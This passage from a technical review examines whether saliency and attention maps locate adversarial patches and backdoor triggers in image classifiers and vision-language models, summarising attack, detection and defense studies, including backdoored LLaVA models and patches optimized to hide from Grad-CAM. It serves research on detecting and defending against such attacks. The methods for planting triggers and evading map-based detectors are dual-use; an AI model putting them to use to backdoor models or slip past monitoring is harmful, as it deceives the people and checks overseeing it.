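| One high-attention region throughout | 38% | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| M-Attack, random regions | 41% | 44% | 36% | 35% |
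| SAGA, a sequence of regions | 46% | 59% | 52% | 42% |

Attacking only one high-attention region did worse than M-Attack's random sampling on all four models. On Gemini, it also did much worse than attacking random regions in SAGA's sequence, which reached 47.2 percent. For this attack, spreading the changes over the image mattered far more than starting in a high-attention region.

One reason is that each pixel can change by at most 16 levels. Once the pixels in a region reach that limit, further work there achieves little, while the rest of the photograph still supports the original description. The attacker's goal matters too. Replacing the description of a whole scene probably requires changes in many places, but an attacker who only wants to turn the total on an invoice from "418" into another number might do much better by changing only the small area where it appears. The experiment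 doesn't test that case.

A second reason, according to Kwak and colleagues, is that the attention map changes during the attack. They restricted an attack on Qwen3-VL-8B to the tenth of patches with the most attention, then measured attention again. Average attention on those patches fell by half, so attention on the others had to rise. If the other patches' attention logits had stayed the same, each would have gained about 32 percent. Instead, the tenth with the next-highest attention gained 43 percent, and the remaining four fifths gained 27 percent.

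Kwak and colleagues take this as a reason to move on to the next-brightest regions. On average, a patch in those regions gained about two and a half times as much attention as a dim patch. But there are eight times as many dim patches, so the dim part of the image received about three quarters of the attention gained. A map of the clean photograph becomes outdated as the attack proceeds, because much of the attention moves to places that were dim on it.

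### Generic and tailored patches

Fendley, Lennon and colleagues had compared high- and low-saliency locations on image classifiers several years earlier, in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020). They optimized each adversarial patch to make ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, report one of 100 target classes whatever photograph the patch appeared in. They placed the patches where a gradient-based saliency map was highest, where it was lowest, or at random, both during optimization and in tests on 512 photographs.

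Success depended heavily on the target class. The table shows the average success rate for the 15 classes in the middle of the range.

| Patch optimized at | Tested at highest saliency | Tested at random | Tested at lowest saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest saliency | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Random locations | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Lowest saliency | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |

Fendley and colleagues describe the gain from placing patches in high-saliency locations as slight and not statistically significant, and they recommend random placement as nearly as good. That description fits the 15 easiest classes, where patches optimized at random locations succeeded 96.0 percent of the time when placed where saliency was highest and 94.8 percent when placed at random.

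The effect appears to be real for the middle classes. Patches optimized at random locations scored 5.6 points higher when placed at the point of highest saliency than when placed at random, and 13 points higher than when placed at the point of lowest saliency. Based on the variation among the 15 classes, the standard error of the 5.6-point difference is only about 1.5 points. In the 15 hardest classes, the same patches scored 42.7 percent at the highest saliency, 34.9 percent at random locations and 23.8 percent at the lowest saliency, which is again the order the map predicts.

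The last row of the table breaks that pattern. Patches optimized for low-saliency locations worked best in those locations, with a success rate of 88.5 percent, almost the same as the 88.8 percent for patches both optimized and tested at the highest saliency. In the hardest classes, the success rate was slightly higher at the low-saliency locations, at 49.7 percent compared with 47.5 percent.

Worst-case vulnerability depends on the most damaging alteration at each location, so the comparison between patches tailored to their locations is more relevant. Those patches worked almost equally well in high- and low-saliency regions. The saliency map did help predict where a generic patch would work, which matters if an attacker has a printed sticker and can't redesign it.

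### How much a better location could gain

Comparing bright and random placements doesn't show how close either comes to the best location. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, measured this by moving ready-made patches across ImageNet photographs two pixels at a time and running ResNet-50 at each position. They call the resulting dataset PatchMap.

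They also tested a quick method that places the patch where it covers as much of an object as possible. The table shows how often the patch caused an error on photographs that ResNet-50 classifies correctly without it. The last column is the share of the gap between random and best placement that the guide closed.

| Patch and width | Random | Object-guided | Best location | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
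| "Plate", 50 pixels | 39% | 46% | 84% | 16% |
| "Plate", 25 pixels | 19% | 21% | 79% | 3% |
| "Guitar", 50 pixels | 32% | 36% | 94% | 6% |
| "Guitar", 25 pixels | 19% | 22% | 82% | 5% |

With the larger "Plate" patch, which covers 5 percent of the image, the guide recovered about a sixth of the available gain, and it recovered much less in the other three cases. Location matters a lot for these fixed patches, but covering the object is a poor way to find the best location.

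The best location is a demanding standard, because it is the most successful of thousands of attempts on the same photograph, while the guide is tested on a single attempt. An attacker who can run the model thousands of times doesn't need a map.

These figures also probably represent only a small part of the collection of 50,000 photographs. Testing every photograph with ten patches at three sizes would require about 19 billion runs, but Kimhi and colleagues report about 110 million, less than 1 percent of that. They skipped positions where the patch would extend past the edge, but this can't account for such a large difference. They also state in the text that the guide's average advantage over random placement is 8 points, while the results in their table range from 2 to 7 points and average about 4.

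The guide is a segmentation map, not a saliency map. It comes from DeepLab, a separate network trained to mark which pixels belong to objects. The map is the same for every classifier under attack and contains no information about how the classifier reached its decision, so the experiment measures the benefit of covering the object.

Saliency and attention maps often highlight the main object too, so an advantage of a few points over random placement may come from that alone. An experimenter could check by adding object-guided placement as a control. If a saliency map did no better than DeepLab, it would provide no information about that particular model's weaknesses. Covering the object also doesn't reliably work. In an example from Kimhi and colleagues, most of the worst locations lie on the object, but much of the object is not especially vulnerable.

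### Attention inside vision transformers

Results on vision transformers are probably more relevant to VLMs than results on ResNet-50. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) let an attacker change one of an image's 196 patches, with no limit on the pixel values. They chose the patch at random, by the average size of its pixel gradients, or by the total attention it received from the other patches in the fifth layer. They then measured each model's accuracy after the attack on 2,500 ImageNet photographs.

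| Model | Random patch | Highest gradient | Highest attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.21% | 6.49% | 4.01% |
| DeiT-S | 7.41% | 11.70% | 6.25% |
| DeiT-B | 24.76% | 24.67% | 22.12% |
| ResNet-18 | 20.43% | 12.66% | |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57% | 24.00% | |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09% | 22.64% | |

On the three DeiT models, which are vision transformers, attention beat random choice by 1.2, 1.2 and 2.6 points. The 95 percent margins of error are about 1.2, 1.4 and 2.3 points, again treating the results as separate samples. The advantage is more credible because it appears on all three models, but it is small. Random placement already defeated DeiT-Ti on almost 95 percent of the photographs, so a better location could not add much.

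The choice of layer matters about as much as the choice to use attention. When Fu and colleagues selected the patch with attention from each of DeiT-B's first six layers in turn, the remaining accuracy ranged from 21.03 to 23.96 percent. The highest figure is less than a point below the accuracy with a random patch. The fifth layer gives 21.03 percent in this comparison but 22.12 percent in the one above, a difference almost as large as the whole benefit of attention on the two smaller models.

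On the convolutional networks, choosing the patch to attack by its gradient lowered accuracy by 7.6 to 9.5 points more than choosing it at random. On DeiT-S, attacking the patch with the highest gradient was less effective than attacking a random one. It left accuracy 4.3 points higher, a difference well outside sampling error. Testing the method only on a ResNet would not have revealed this failure.

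Location also mattered less when the attacker could change more patches. With two patches, DeiT-B's accuracy fell to 2.22 percent when they were chosen at random and 1.32 percent when they were chosen by attention. With four, it was 0.04 percent for all three methods.

### An attack from the corner

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, put the patch in the top left corner of every photograph instead of using a map to choose the location. The patch covered 0.5 percent of the image, and they compared different ways of optimizing its contents. The table shows the remaining accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

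| Model | No attack | Standard attack | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 13.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | 49.0% |

A patch placed in a corner chosen in advance defeated two of these transformers almost completely. On DeiT-B, improving the attack while keeping the patch in that corner lowered accuracy by 23 points, whereas Fu and colleagues gained only 2.6 points by using attention to choose the patch. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different attacks and photographs, but it suggests that a patch's content matters far more than its location in these models.

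A weak attack can also make a location look safer than it is. When the standard attack targeted the corner of the image, DeiT-T still got one photograph in five right, but the stronger attack reduced that to none. The same problem could affect any ranking of bright and dim regions by vulnerability.

The strongest attack on the transformers draws attention to the patch. Lovisotto and colleagues designed it to make the patch's key vector more similar to the queries of the other patches, so that they attend to it instead of to the rest of the photograph. The attacker in the three-patch example succeeded the same way, and patch 3 became dangerous only after its weight rose. An attention map of the clean image shows how much attention each patch receives before the attack, which gives little information about how much an attacker could attract.

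Lovisotto and colleagues also explain why standard attacks tend to miss this weakness. In the models they examined, the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth the size of the part that passes through the values. An attack that follows the gradient therefore mostly optimizes what the patch contributes and does little to increase the attention it draws. For the same reason, a gradient map mostly fails to show how much attention a patch could draw.

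This experiment shows that an attacker can succeed without knowing which regions the model attends to. Berger and colleagues found that VLMs often give corners extra attention, so the experiment does not compare low-attention with high-attention locations. A corner patch was much less effective against ResNet-50, and Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that a center patch could do more damage to that model. That agrees with the Patch-Fool results, in which location made a larger difference for convolutional networks than for transformers.

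A patch can also affect parts of the image far away from it. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked four versions of DETR, a transformer-based object detector, with a patch near the top left corner that covered less than 0.64 percent of the image. Mean average precision, which measures detection quality from 0 to 100, fell from 53–57 to 2–21. They excluded detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the loss came from objects elsewhere in the scene. The test used only 100 images, but the drop is far too large to be chance. A mark in the margin of an invoice might likewise disrupt how a model reads the total.

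### Success without a control

Some attack papers assume, without testing it, that a saliency map marks vulnerable places. *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (Bai, Luo and Zhao, 2021) calls a Grad-CAM map a "vulnerability map" and places the patch at the map's peak. The patches covered less than 2 percent of the image and fooled the classifier Inception V3 99.58 percent of the time, compared with 48 to 88 percent for three earlier methods.

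That result does not show that Grad-CAM finds weak spots, because Bai and colleagues also used a new method to generate the patches and did not place those patches at random or low-scoring locations for comparison. If the same patches had succeeded 99 percent of the time at random locations, the map would have contributed almost nothing. The test set was also narrow, with 100 photographs from ten classes.

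Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, want patches that people won't notice, so they place them where Grad-CAM scores are high and the photograph's texture hides changes well. Because this location balances two criteria, it may not be where the model is weakest.

Dutta and Zhang's attack succeeded on 99.1 to 99.6 percent of ImageNet photographs across four classifiers, with patches covering 14 percent of the image. Two older attacks with conspicuous patches of the same size succeeded 93.6 to 100 percent of the time. Because nearly every attack worked, we can't tell from the success rates whether the location helped. The ablation studies they describe vary the patch size, the penalty for visible changes, the update rule and the number of steps, but don't compare placement by Grad-CAM with random placement.

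A smaller patch would have made such a comparison more informative. When Dutta and Zhang reduced the patch to 2 percent of the image, the success rate on one classifier fell to 72.2 percent, which leaves room for the patch's location to raise or lower it.

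## Planted flaws: whether maps reveal a known defect

In most of the tests so far, nobody knew for certain which part of an image a correct map would highlight. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw in a model. For example, they could train an invoice reader on pages where a small blue logo always appears with the answer "0 dollars". If the model then answers "0 dollars" whenever the logo is present and reads all other invoices normally, the logo causes the error and a good map should highlight it. Security researchers call such a planted association a backdoor and the logo its trigger. A spurious cue works the same way but usually gets into the training data by accident, like the snow in the husky example.

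### Birds on sky, dogs in bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested image classifiers with four kinds of bug: a spurious background, wrong training labels, accidentally reset weights, and inputs unlike the training data. To create the spurious background, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting model classified pictures of sky and bamboo without animals with 97 percent accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

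They compared maps from 15 attribution methods with two reference maps, using SSIM. The first reference spread all importance evenly over the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. The second reference weighted the background by the method's own map of the empty scene. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this one, and VarGrad scored highest. VarGrad probably scored so low against the first reference because its maps consist of a few bright specks, unlike an evenly filled background.

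Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can identify this bug. But they calibrated the scores against random noise, which is an easy standard. The scores don't show how much background the same methods would highlight for a model that had learned to recognize the animals.

The maps were less useful for the other bugs. When the researchers flipped 10 percent of the training labels, the map of a mislabeled picture looked much like the map from a model trained with the right label (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99). In another test, they compared gradient maps of clothing pictures from a model trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits. The maps had an SSIM of 0.70. The rank correlation between their pixels was almost zero, but a person comparing the maps by eye would miss that difference.

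In one study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each model for sale. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, both models had a median of 3. Most participants noticed that the maps for the background-reliant model highlighted the wrong place, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Testers would see no such errors from a backdoored invoice reader until someone showed it the trigger.

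### Scoring maps against a trigger

The experimenter knows exactly where a backdoor trigger is, so a map can be checked against it. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted backdoors in 36 ImageNet classifiers, using squares and other small patterns as triggers. They tested seven attribution methods on 100 images. For each map, they ran an edge detector and drew a box around all the detected edges. They divided the area where the box and trigger overlapped by the total area the two covered. Then they restored the original pixels inside the box and counted how often the model returned to the right label.

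Averaged over their 18 models with a single gray square as the trigger, the results are:

| Method | Overlap with the trigger | Right label after restoring the box |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.46 | 74% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 60% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 74% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 58% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 71% |
| LIME | 0.43 | 82% |

Different methods do best in the two columns because a loose box can remove a trigger without identifying it. On ResNet-50 with a 20 × 20 trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM's overlap was only 0.16, but restoring the box corrected every image. If the box always contained the whole trigger, it was about 50 × 50 pixels, which is too large to show what the trigger looks like.

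Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation have the best overlaps, but both failed the original randomization test. A gray square has sharp edges, so a method that traces edges will outline it even if the model ignores it. The edge detector that draws the boxes may add to this advantage. Ruling out this explanation would require stamping the same squares on images for a clean model and checking that its maps don't highlight them, but Lin and colleagues report maps only for backdoored models.

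Larger triggers were harder to remove. LIME's recovery rate fell from 94 percent for squares 20 pixels wide to 67 percent for squares 60 pixels wide, partly because the remaining piece of a trigger can still cause the error. Occlusion did worst, recovering 9 percent of images on VGG-16 and 15 percent on ResNet-50 when 60-pixel squares were placed at random. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its fixed grid, which lines up poorly with randomly placed squares. It may also be because covering one part of a large square leaves enough of it to set off the backdoor.

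A faithful map can also have a low overlap. If the model has learned to react to one corner of the square, the map will highlight only that corner.

### Cues the user suspects and cues nobody suspects

In both studies, the people judging the maps knew what they were looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the judges don't. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs in which one class always carried a cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

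To verify each flaw, they added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes. The model counted as flawed if it switched more than 85 percent of these images to the cue's class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10 percent for every cue and class.

They then drew maps for tagged images and used SSIM to compare each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag. The first number in each cell is for models that rely on the tag, and the second is for normal models, which ignore it.

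| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps score nearly as high at finding the tag in the normal model as in the model with the planted flaw, and gradient maps of dogs score higher in the normal model. So a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it. An engineer who saw the logo highlighted on an invoice could easily raise a false alarm. The 2020 study and Lin and colleagues lacked this comparison with a normal model.

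For the blurred background, maps from the flawed hand X-ray models scored only 0.13 to 0.21 against the ideal map, which suggests that the methods miss a cue without a distinct shape. This result is less certain because another table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison.

A user who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at a tagged image. On untagged hand X-rays, the gradient maps of flawed and normal models did differ, with an SSIM of 0.37, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale. But someone who has received a single model has no normal version to compare it with, and the study doesn't report how much the maps of two normal models differ. A faithful map also couldn't show the tag on an image that doesn't contain one, just as it couldn't show the missing "PAID" stamp.

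Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models from 1 to 5, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They warned some participants about possible spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad maps, they tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies through example images, and a method that finds the most influential training images. The median ratings were:

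| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

SmoothGrad maps seem to have made people somewhat more doubtful about the flawed model, but not enough to reject it. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. TCAV requires the user to name the cue first, so it can't reveal one that nobody has thought of.

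Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps can confirm a suspected, visible cue if the user computes the map on an image that contains the cue and for the class linked to it. But a user who can do this can also test the cue more directly, without a map, by adding it to other images and checking whether the predictions change. The researchers established the flaws this way. Maps would be more valuable for finding cues the user doesn't already suspect, but the evidence for that use is the weakest.

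*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may detect unknown cues. But it also compares explanations from models with and without the cue, so it measures whether the explanations contain information about the cue rather than whether someone with one model would notice it. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) uses a planted cue only to choose between attribution methods before a user starts debugging.

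### Locating image triggers in VLMs

In the VLM studies from 2025 and 2026, the planted flaw is usually a backdoor, and several studies look for it in the attention weights. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 3,000 examples. Half contained a trigger and trained the model to write "You have been hacked lol." On triggered images, attention in the middle layers moved from the question to the image. In the paper's examples, the tokens with unusually high attention lie on the trigger.

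Researchers blocked every visual token whose attention exceeded a threshold in any head. On VQAv2, this cut the attack success rate for six kinds of trigger from 98.8–100 percent to 0–3.1 percent. Removing a random 90 percent of the visual tokens instead left the rate at 98.8–100 percent for the three triggers they tried. This is unusually strong evidence that attention identifies the tokens the attack depends on.

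This evidence is weaker because the default threshold, 0.0001, may be so low that the method blocks much of the image along with the trigger. A head that spread just 6 percent of its attention evenly over LLaVA's 576 visual tokens would put all of them above that threshold. However, a threshold ten times higher also brought attack success close to zero, so blocking nearly everything is probably not the whole explanation. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens would show whether it matters which tokens are blocked.

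Zhang and colleagues compare the image's attention with the question's to decide which inputs to clean. This caught nearly all triggered inputs. About ten clean reference images were enough to bring the false-alarm rate below about 20 percent, and more images lowered it further. The hardest attack to detect was TrojVLM, which inserts the target phrase into an otherwise sensible answer. The researchers suspect it shifts attention only mildly because it leaves most of the answer's meaning intact.

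*TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) shows that BYE, an earlier detector that looks for attention concentrated in one spot, can miss a trigger spread over the whole image. Attention spread evenly over four patches has an entropy of 1.39, compared with 6.36 for 576 patches, so a patch trigger should stand out. But a faint pattern blended into the entire image may not lower the entropy at all.

Their own method, TCAP, ignores where in the image attention falls. It adds up each head's attention to the system instructions, the image and the question, and looks for heads in which a minority of training examples stands apart. With triggers in 10 percent of the training data for ScienceQA, a set of science questions, the detectors had these F1 scores, in percent:

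| Trigger | BYE: InternVL2.5 / LLaVA-NeXT / Qwen3-VL | TCAP: same models |
|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 98 / 7 / 25 | 100 / 100 / 96 |
| Blended pattern | 0 / 3 / 16 | 98 / 99 / 95 |
| Wave pattern | 10 / 8 / 10 | 92 / 90 / 87 |
| Slight warping | 4 / 8 / 17 | 99 / 82 / 93 |
| Change in frequencies | 10 / 9 / 17 | 85 / 88 / 83 |

BYE's failure on diffuse triggers is unsurprising, but it also failed on the visible patch in two of the three models. On Qwen3-VL it flagged 99.9 percent of the patched examples, but only 14.5 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned. With 1,000 poisoned and 9,000 clean examples, that is about 5,900 false alarms, compared with about 27 for TCAP. Liu and colleagues infer that newer models don't necessarily focus their attention on a patch trigger, so a heatmap may not reveal even a visible one.

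TCAP does better because it uses how attention is split between the image and the text, which a normalized heatmap discards. It also picks out the few heads that react to the trigger. When Liu and colleagues averaged over all heads instead, the F1 score for blended triggers fell to between 15 and 43 percent. However, TCAP can identify only which training examples are poisoned, not which part of the picture contains the trigger.

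*EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect backdoors without any triggered images. It runs a suspect model and the developer's official version on the same clean images and compares the entropy of attention in the first language-model layer. Across the VLMs LLaVA and Otter and three attacks, it reports an average F1 score of 98.5 percent and an AUROC of 0.966. The method identifies a tampered model but provides no information about its trigger.

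How well these detectors work seems to depend on the attack. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*. Their AUROC was close to 1.0 for most standard triggers, but between 0.55 and 0.96 for TrojVLM and VLOOD, which both insert a phrase into a normal answer.

### Triggers made of words or meaning

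A trigger word is easier to locate because it is a separate token. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes backdoored text models in which certain attention heads focus on the trigger regardless of context. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) finds a similar pattern in vision-language models. For the caption "zzzz a man with glasses", a clean model attends mainly to the start-of-text token, while the backdoored model attends to the trigger "zzzz".

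*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) uses attribution to explain a detector's alarm instead of the model's answer. In an image retrieval task with the model BLIP, the detector caught 92.4 percent of 1,500 manipulated examples and raised false alarms on 9.93 percent of clean ones. Removing the word with the highest attribution cleared the alarm in 87.8 percent of the examples. On Qwen3-VL, the detector caught all 500 triggered prompts, with 2.6 percent false alarms. But if one query in 1,000 contained a trigger, fewer than 1 percent of the BLIP alarms and about 4 percent of the Qwen3-VL alarms would be genuine.

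Some text triggers are sentence structures rather than words. On these, TCAP's F1 scores ranged from 88 to nearly 100 percent, compared with 100 percent for the prefix "Hello!". A sentence structure is not contained in any single token, so a map that scores tokens one by one has nothing definite to highlight.

No one seems to have measured how well maps locate semantic triggers in VLMs, such as an ordinary object that sets off the backdoor. Such a trigger would be especially hard to recognize, because a highlighted umbrella in a street scene looks harmless.

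Some of the more successful searches for unknown triggers don't use maps. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tries to reconstruct a trigger by optimizing a faint change over the whole image, and detects 94 percent of poisoned CLIP models, though nobody has verified it on semantic triggers. *GARD* (2026) probed a CLIP model whose planted trigger was a 16 × 16 patch in the bottom right corner. A 32 × 32 patch optimized for the center of the image raised the attacker's chosen class more than any of the other 999 classes. A map that correctly marked the corner would therefore have shown the security engineer where the trigger was, but not where else an attacker could exploit the same weakness. For another backdoor, though, the chosen class ranked first when the probe changed the whole image but only 218th when it was a local patch.

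### From planted flaws to natural ones

Chaszczewicz warns that results on data with a known right answer don't necessarily generalize to real datasets. Planted flaws are easier to detect in at least two ways. They are strong: the backdoors work almost every time, and Adebayo and colleagues kept only flaws that switched at least 85 percent of predictions. A natural shortcut may change the prediction only in close cases. Most planted flaws also have a clear outline, which many natural ones lack. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, which may leave traces all over an X-ray. The closest planted equivalent is the blurred background, which the maps apparently did badly at revealing.

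A map's failure on a planted flaw is more informative than its success. If a map misses a gray square that controls the model's answer, it is unlikely to find a subtler cause. Finding the square is an easy test, and a map passes only if it doesn't also highlight the square for a model without the flaw.

The VLM results may carry over even less well to flaws that nobody planted, because the detectors react to side effects of the planting. Fine-tuning on triggered images changes how the model distributes its attention, and *EntropyScan* checks for that change by comparing a suspect model with the official one. If the official model already misreads invoices with a certain letterhead, both models have the flaw and the comparison won't reveal it.

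## Defenses that rely on a map, and attackers who know it

A defender with one model and one suspicious image can use a saliency map to decide where to look for tampering. This works well against many ordinary attacks. It is harder to stop an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the attack to defeat both the defense and the model.

### Why an ordinary patch shows up

A patch that forces a wrong label has to outweigh the rest of the image. It therefore tends to supply most of the evidence for that label, so a saliency map for the label highlights the patch. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) measured this on 50,000 ImageNet photographs in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*. They put a patch covering 8.2 percent of the image in the top left corner and optimized it to make the classifier VGG-19 report a randomly chosen wrong class. On average, 76 percent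 of the heat in the Grad-CAM map for that class fell inside the patch, more than nine times the patch's share of the image area.

The defender can draw the map for whatever label the model gave, without knowing whether that label is wrong. But unaltered images also have a bright region, which on a genuine invoice might be the printed total, so the defender needs a second check to tell a patch from ordinary evidence.

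### Moving the suspicious region to another image

*SentiNet* (2018) is a defense against patches that work on many images. It uses Grad-CAM to find the suspicious region, pastes that region onto clean images, and counts how many of them the model gets wrong. Pasting anything onto a picture can cause an error by covering the main object, so SentiNet also pastes neutral patterns such as noise and records the model's confidence. If noise in the same place does little harm, the region's contents probably caused the errors.

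*Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) develops this idea further. The defense takes a SmoothGrad map, smooths it again so that a single bright pixel cannot determine the outcome, and draws a box around the peak, covering about 20 percent of the image. It pastes the contents of the box onto two clean images, over the least salient area of each to avoid covering the main object. It raises an alarm only if the model then gives both images the same label as the suspicious one.

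Requiring two matches removes many false alarms. Suppose a benign region carries its label to a new image 18 percent of the time, and a patch does so 98 percent of the time. If the two trials are independent, the benign region matches both times in 3 percent of cases and the patch in 96 percent. The measured rates were similar, with the check catching 95.9 percent of patched images and raising false alarms on 3.3 percent of clean ones, averaged over four datasets and three patch sizes.

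The results varied between datasets. With the smallest patch on celebrity faces, the check detected only 69 percent of attacks but had no false alarms. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it detected nearly all attacks but wrongly flagged 8 to 9 percent of clean images. In object photographs, the box often contains a whole object, and if a whole Chihuahua is pasted into a picture of a bird, a model may reasonably classify the picture as "Chihuahua".

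To reduce such errors, Jujutsu erases the suspicious region, fills the gap with an image-generating network, and asks the model again. If the label stays the same, it withdraws the alarm. Chen and colleagues compared the complete method with their own run of SentiNet on ImageNet:

| | SentiNet | Jujutsu |
|---|---|---|
| Patched images detected | 73.0% | 96.9% |
| False alarms on clean images | 7.7% | 1.7% |

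They attribute SentiNet's misses to a step that discards regions shared by the maps for several classes, since those regions can include the patch. Even Jujutsu's lower false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 carried a patch, only about 5 percent of Jujutsu's alarms would be genuine.

Both methods check whether a patch's effect carries over when it is pasted onto another image. Chen and colleagues had very limited success extending Jujutsu to attacks meant to cause any error rather than one chosen label. A patch tailored to a single photograph may also have no effect on another.

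The check may not work on invoices, because it relies on a difference between adversarial patches and natural image regions that may not exist for printed text. If the security engineer pastes the total from one genuine invoice onto another page, a VLM may well read out the pasted total, because genuine text also keeps its meaning when moved. A forged total would produce the same result.

### Training a model to keep its map stable

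An attack that changes pixels slightly all over the image leaves no single region to cut out, but it often shifts the map. A defender could use this shift to detect the attack, but rarely has a clean copy of the same image for comparison. Developers have both versions during training, so some recent defenses for CLIP train the model to produce similar maps for clean and attacked inputs.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Guided Hierarchical Defense for Multimodal Attacks in Vision-Language Models*, observed that attacks shift attention between image and text and distort attention within each. Their training method aligns attention on attacked examples with attention on clean ones, and uses the original model as a constraint to preserve the model's general abilities. It covers attacks on images, on text, and on both together. They report superior performance on 15 datasets, both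 on familiar data and on tasks the model had not trained for.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution*, align a map that contains more information than attention weights. The score of image patch *i* is

$$A_i=\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}$$

where $\lambda_i$ measures how well the patch's key matches the query of the token that summarizes the image, $v_{ic}$ is entry *c* of the patch's value vector, and $w_c$ is the gradient of the image-text matching score with respect to that entry of the attention output. For example, a patch with a match of 0.5, values of 2 and −1, and gradients of 0.3 and 0.4 scores 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1. The score therefore includes the values and signs that an attention map omits. When an attack changed only the image, the corresponding map for the text shifted too, which the researchers think happens through the gradients.

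They trained a small set of added vectors on 16 ImageNet photographs per class and left CLIP's own weights unchanged. They then tested the model on ImageNet and ten other datasets, with an attacker who could change each pixel by 1 of 255 brightness levels:

| Model | Average accuracy, no attack | Average accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.9% | 4.3% |
| FAP, the best earlier method | 47.8% | 24.2% |
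| With aligned maps | 49.7% | 24.7% |

FAP, which doesn't align these maps, achieves nearly all of the same improvement over CLIP under attack. The advantage over FAP was larger in another test, on classes left out of the training data, where accuracy under attack was 25.4 percent, compared with 21.9 percent for FAP.

Feng and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. Compared with training on attacked examples alone, the full method raised accuracy under attack on the new classes by 5.2 points. Adding ordinary training on clean images accounted for 3.1 of those points, and aligning the maps accounted for the other 2.1. Some of the gain from aligning the maps may have little to do with explanation. The map contains gradients, so keeping it stable discourages the gradient from changing between the clean and the attacked image, much like training a model to be locally linear.

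The attack in these tests took 100 gradient steps against the prediction. The finished model doesn't use a map to detect attacks, so an attacker who only wants a wrong label has no reason to manipulate one. A stronger attack on the prediction could still lower the 24.7 percent figure. Using the aligned maps for detection would require a separate test, with an attacker who also tries to keep the map looking normal.

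### A patch that the map doesn't highlight

Subramanya and colleagues ran such a test on Grad-CAM. They optimized patches to cause a chosen error while showing little heat on the Grad-CAM map, and compared them with ordinary patches. GAIN, the last network in the table, had been trained with object outlines to produce better maps.

| Network | Ordinary patch: share of heat | Ordinary patch: success | Hidden patch: share of heat | Hidden patch: success |
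|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 76.3% | 100.0% | 6.8% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 100.0% | 8.2% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 99.9% | 5.3% | 93.6% |
| GAIN | 37.9% | 94.3% | 3.2% | 94.7% |

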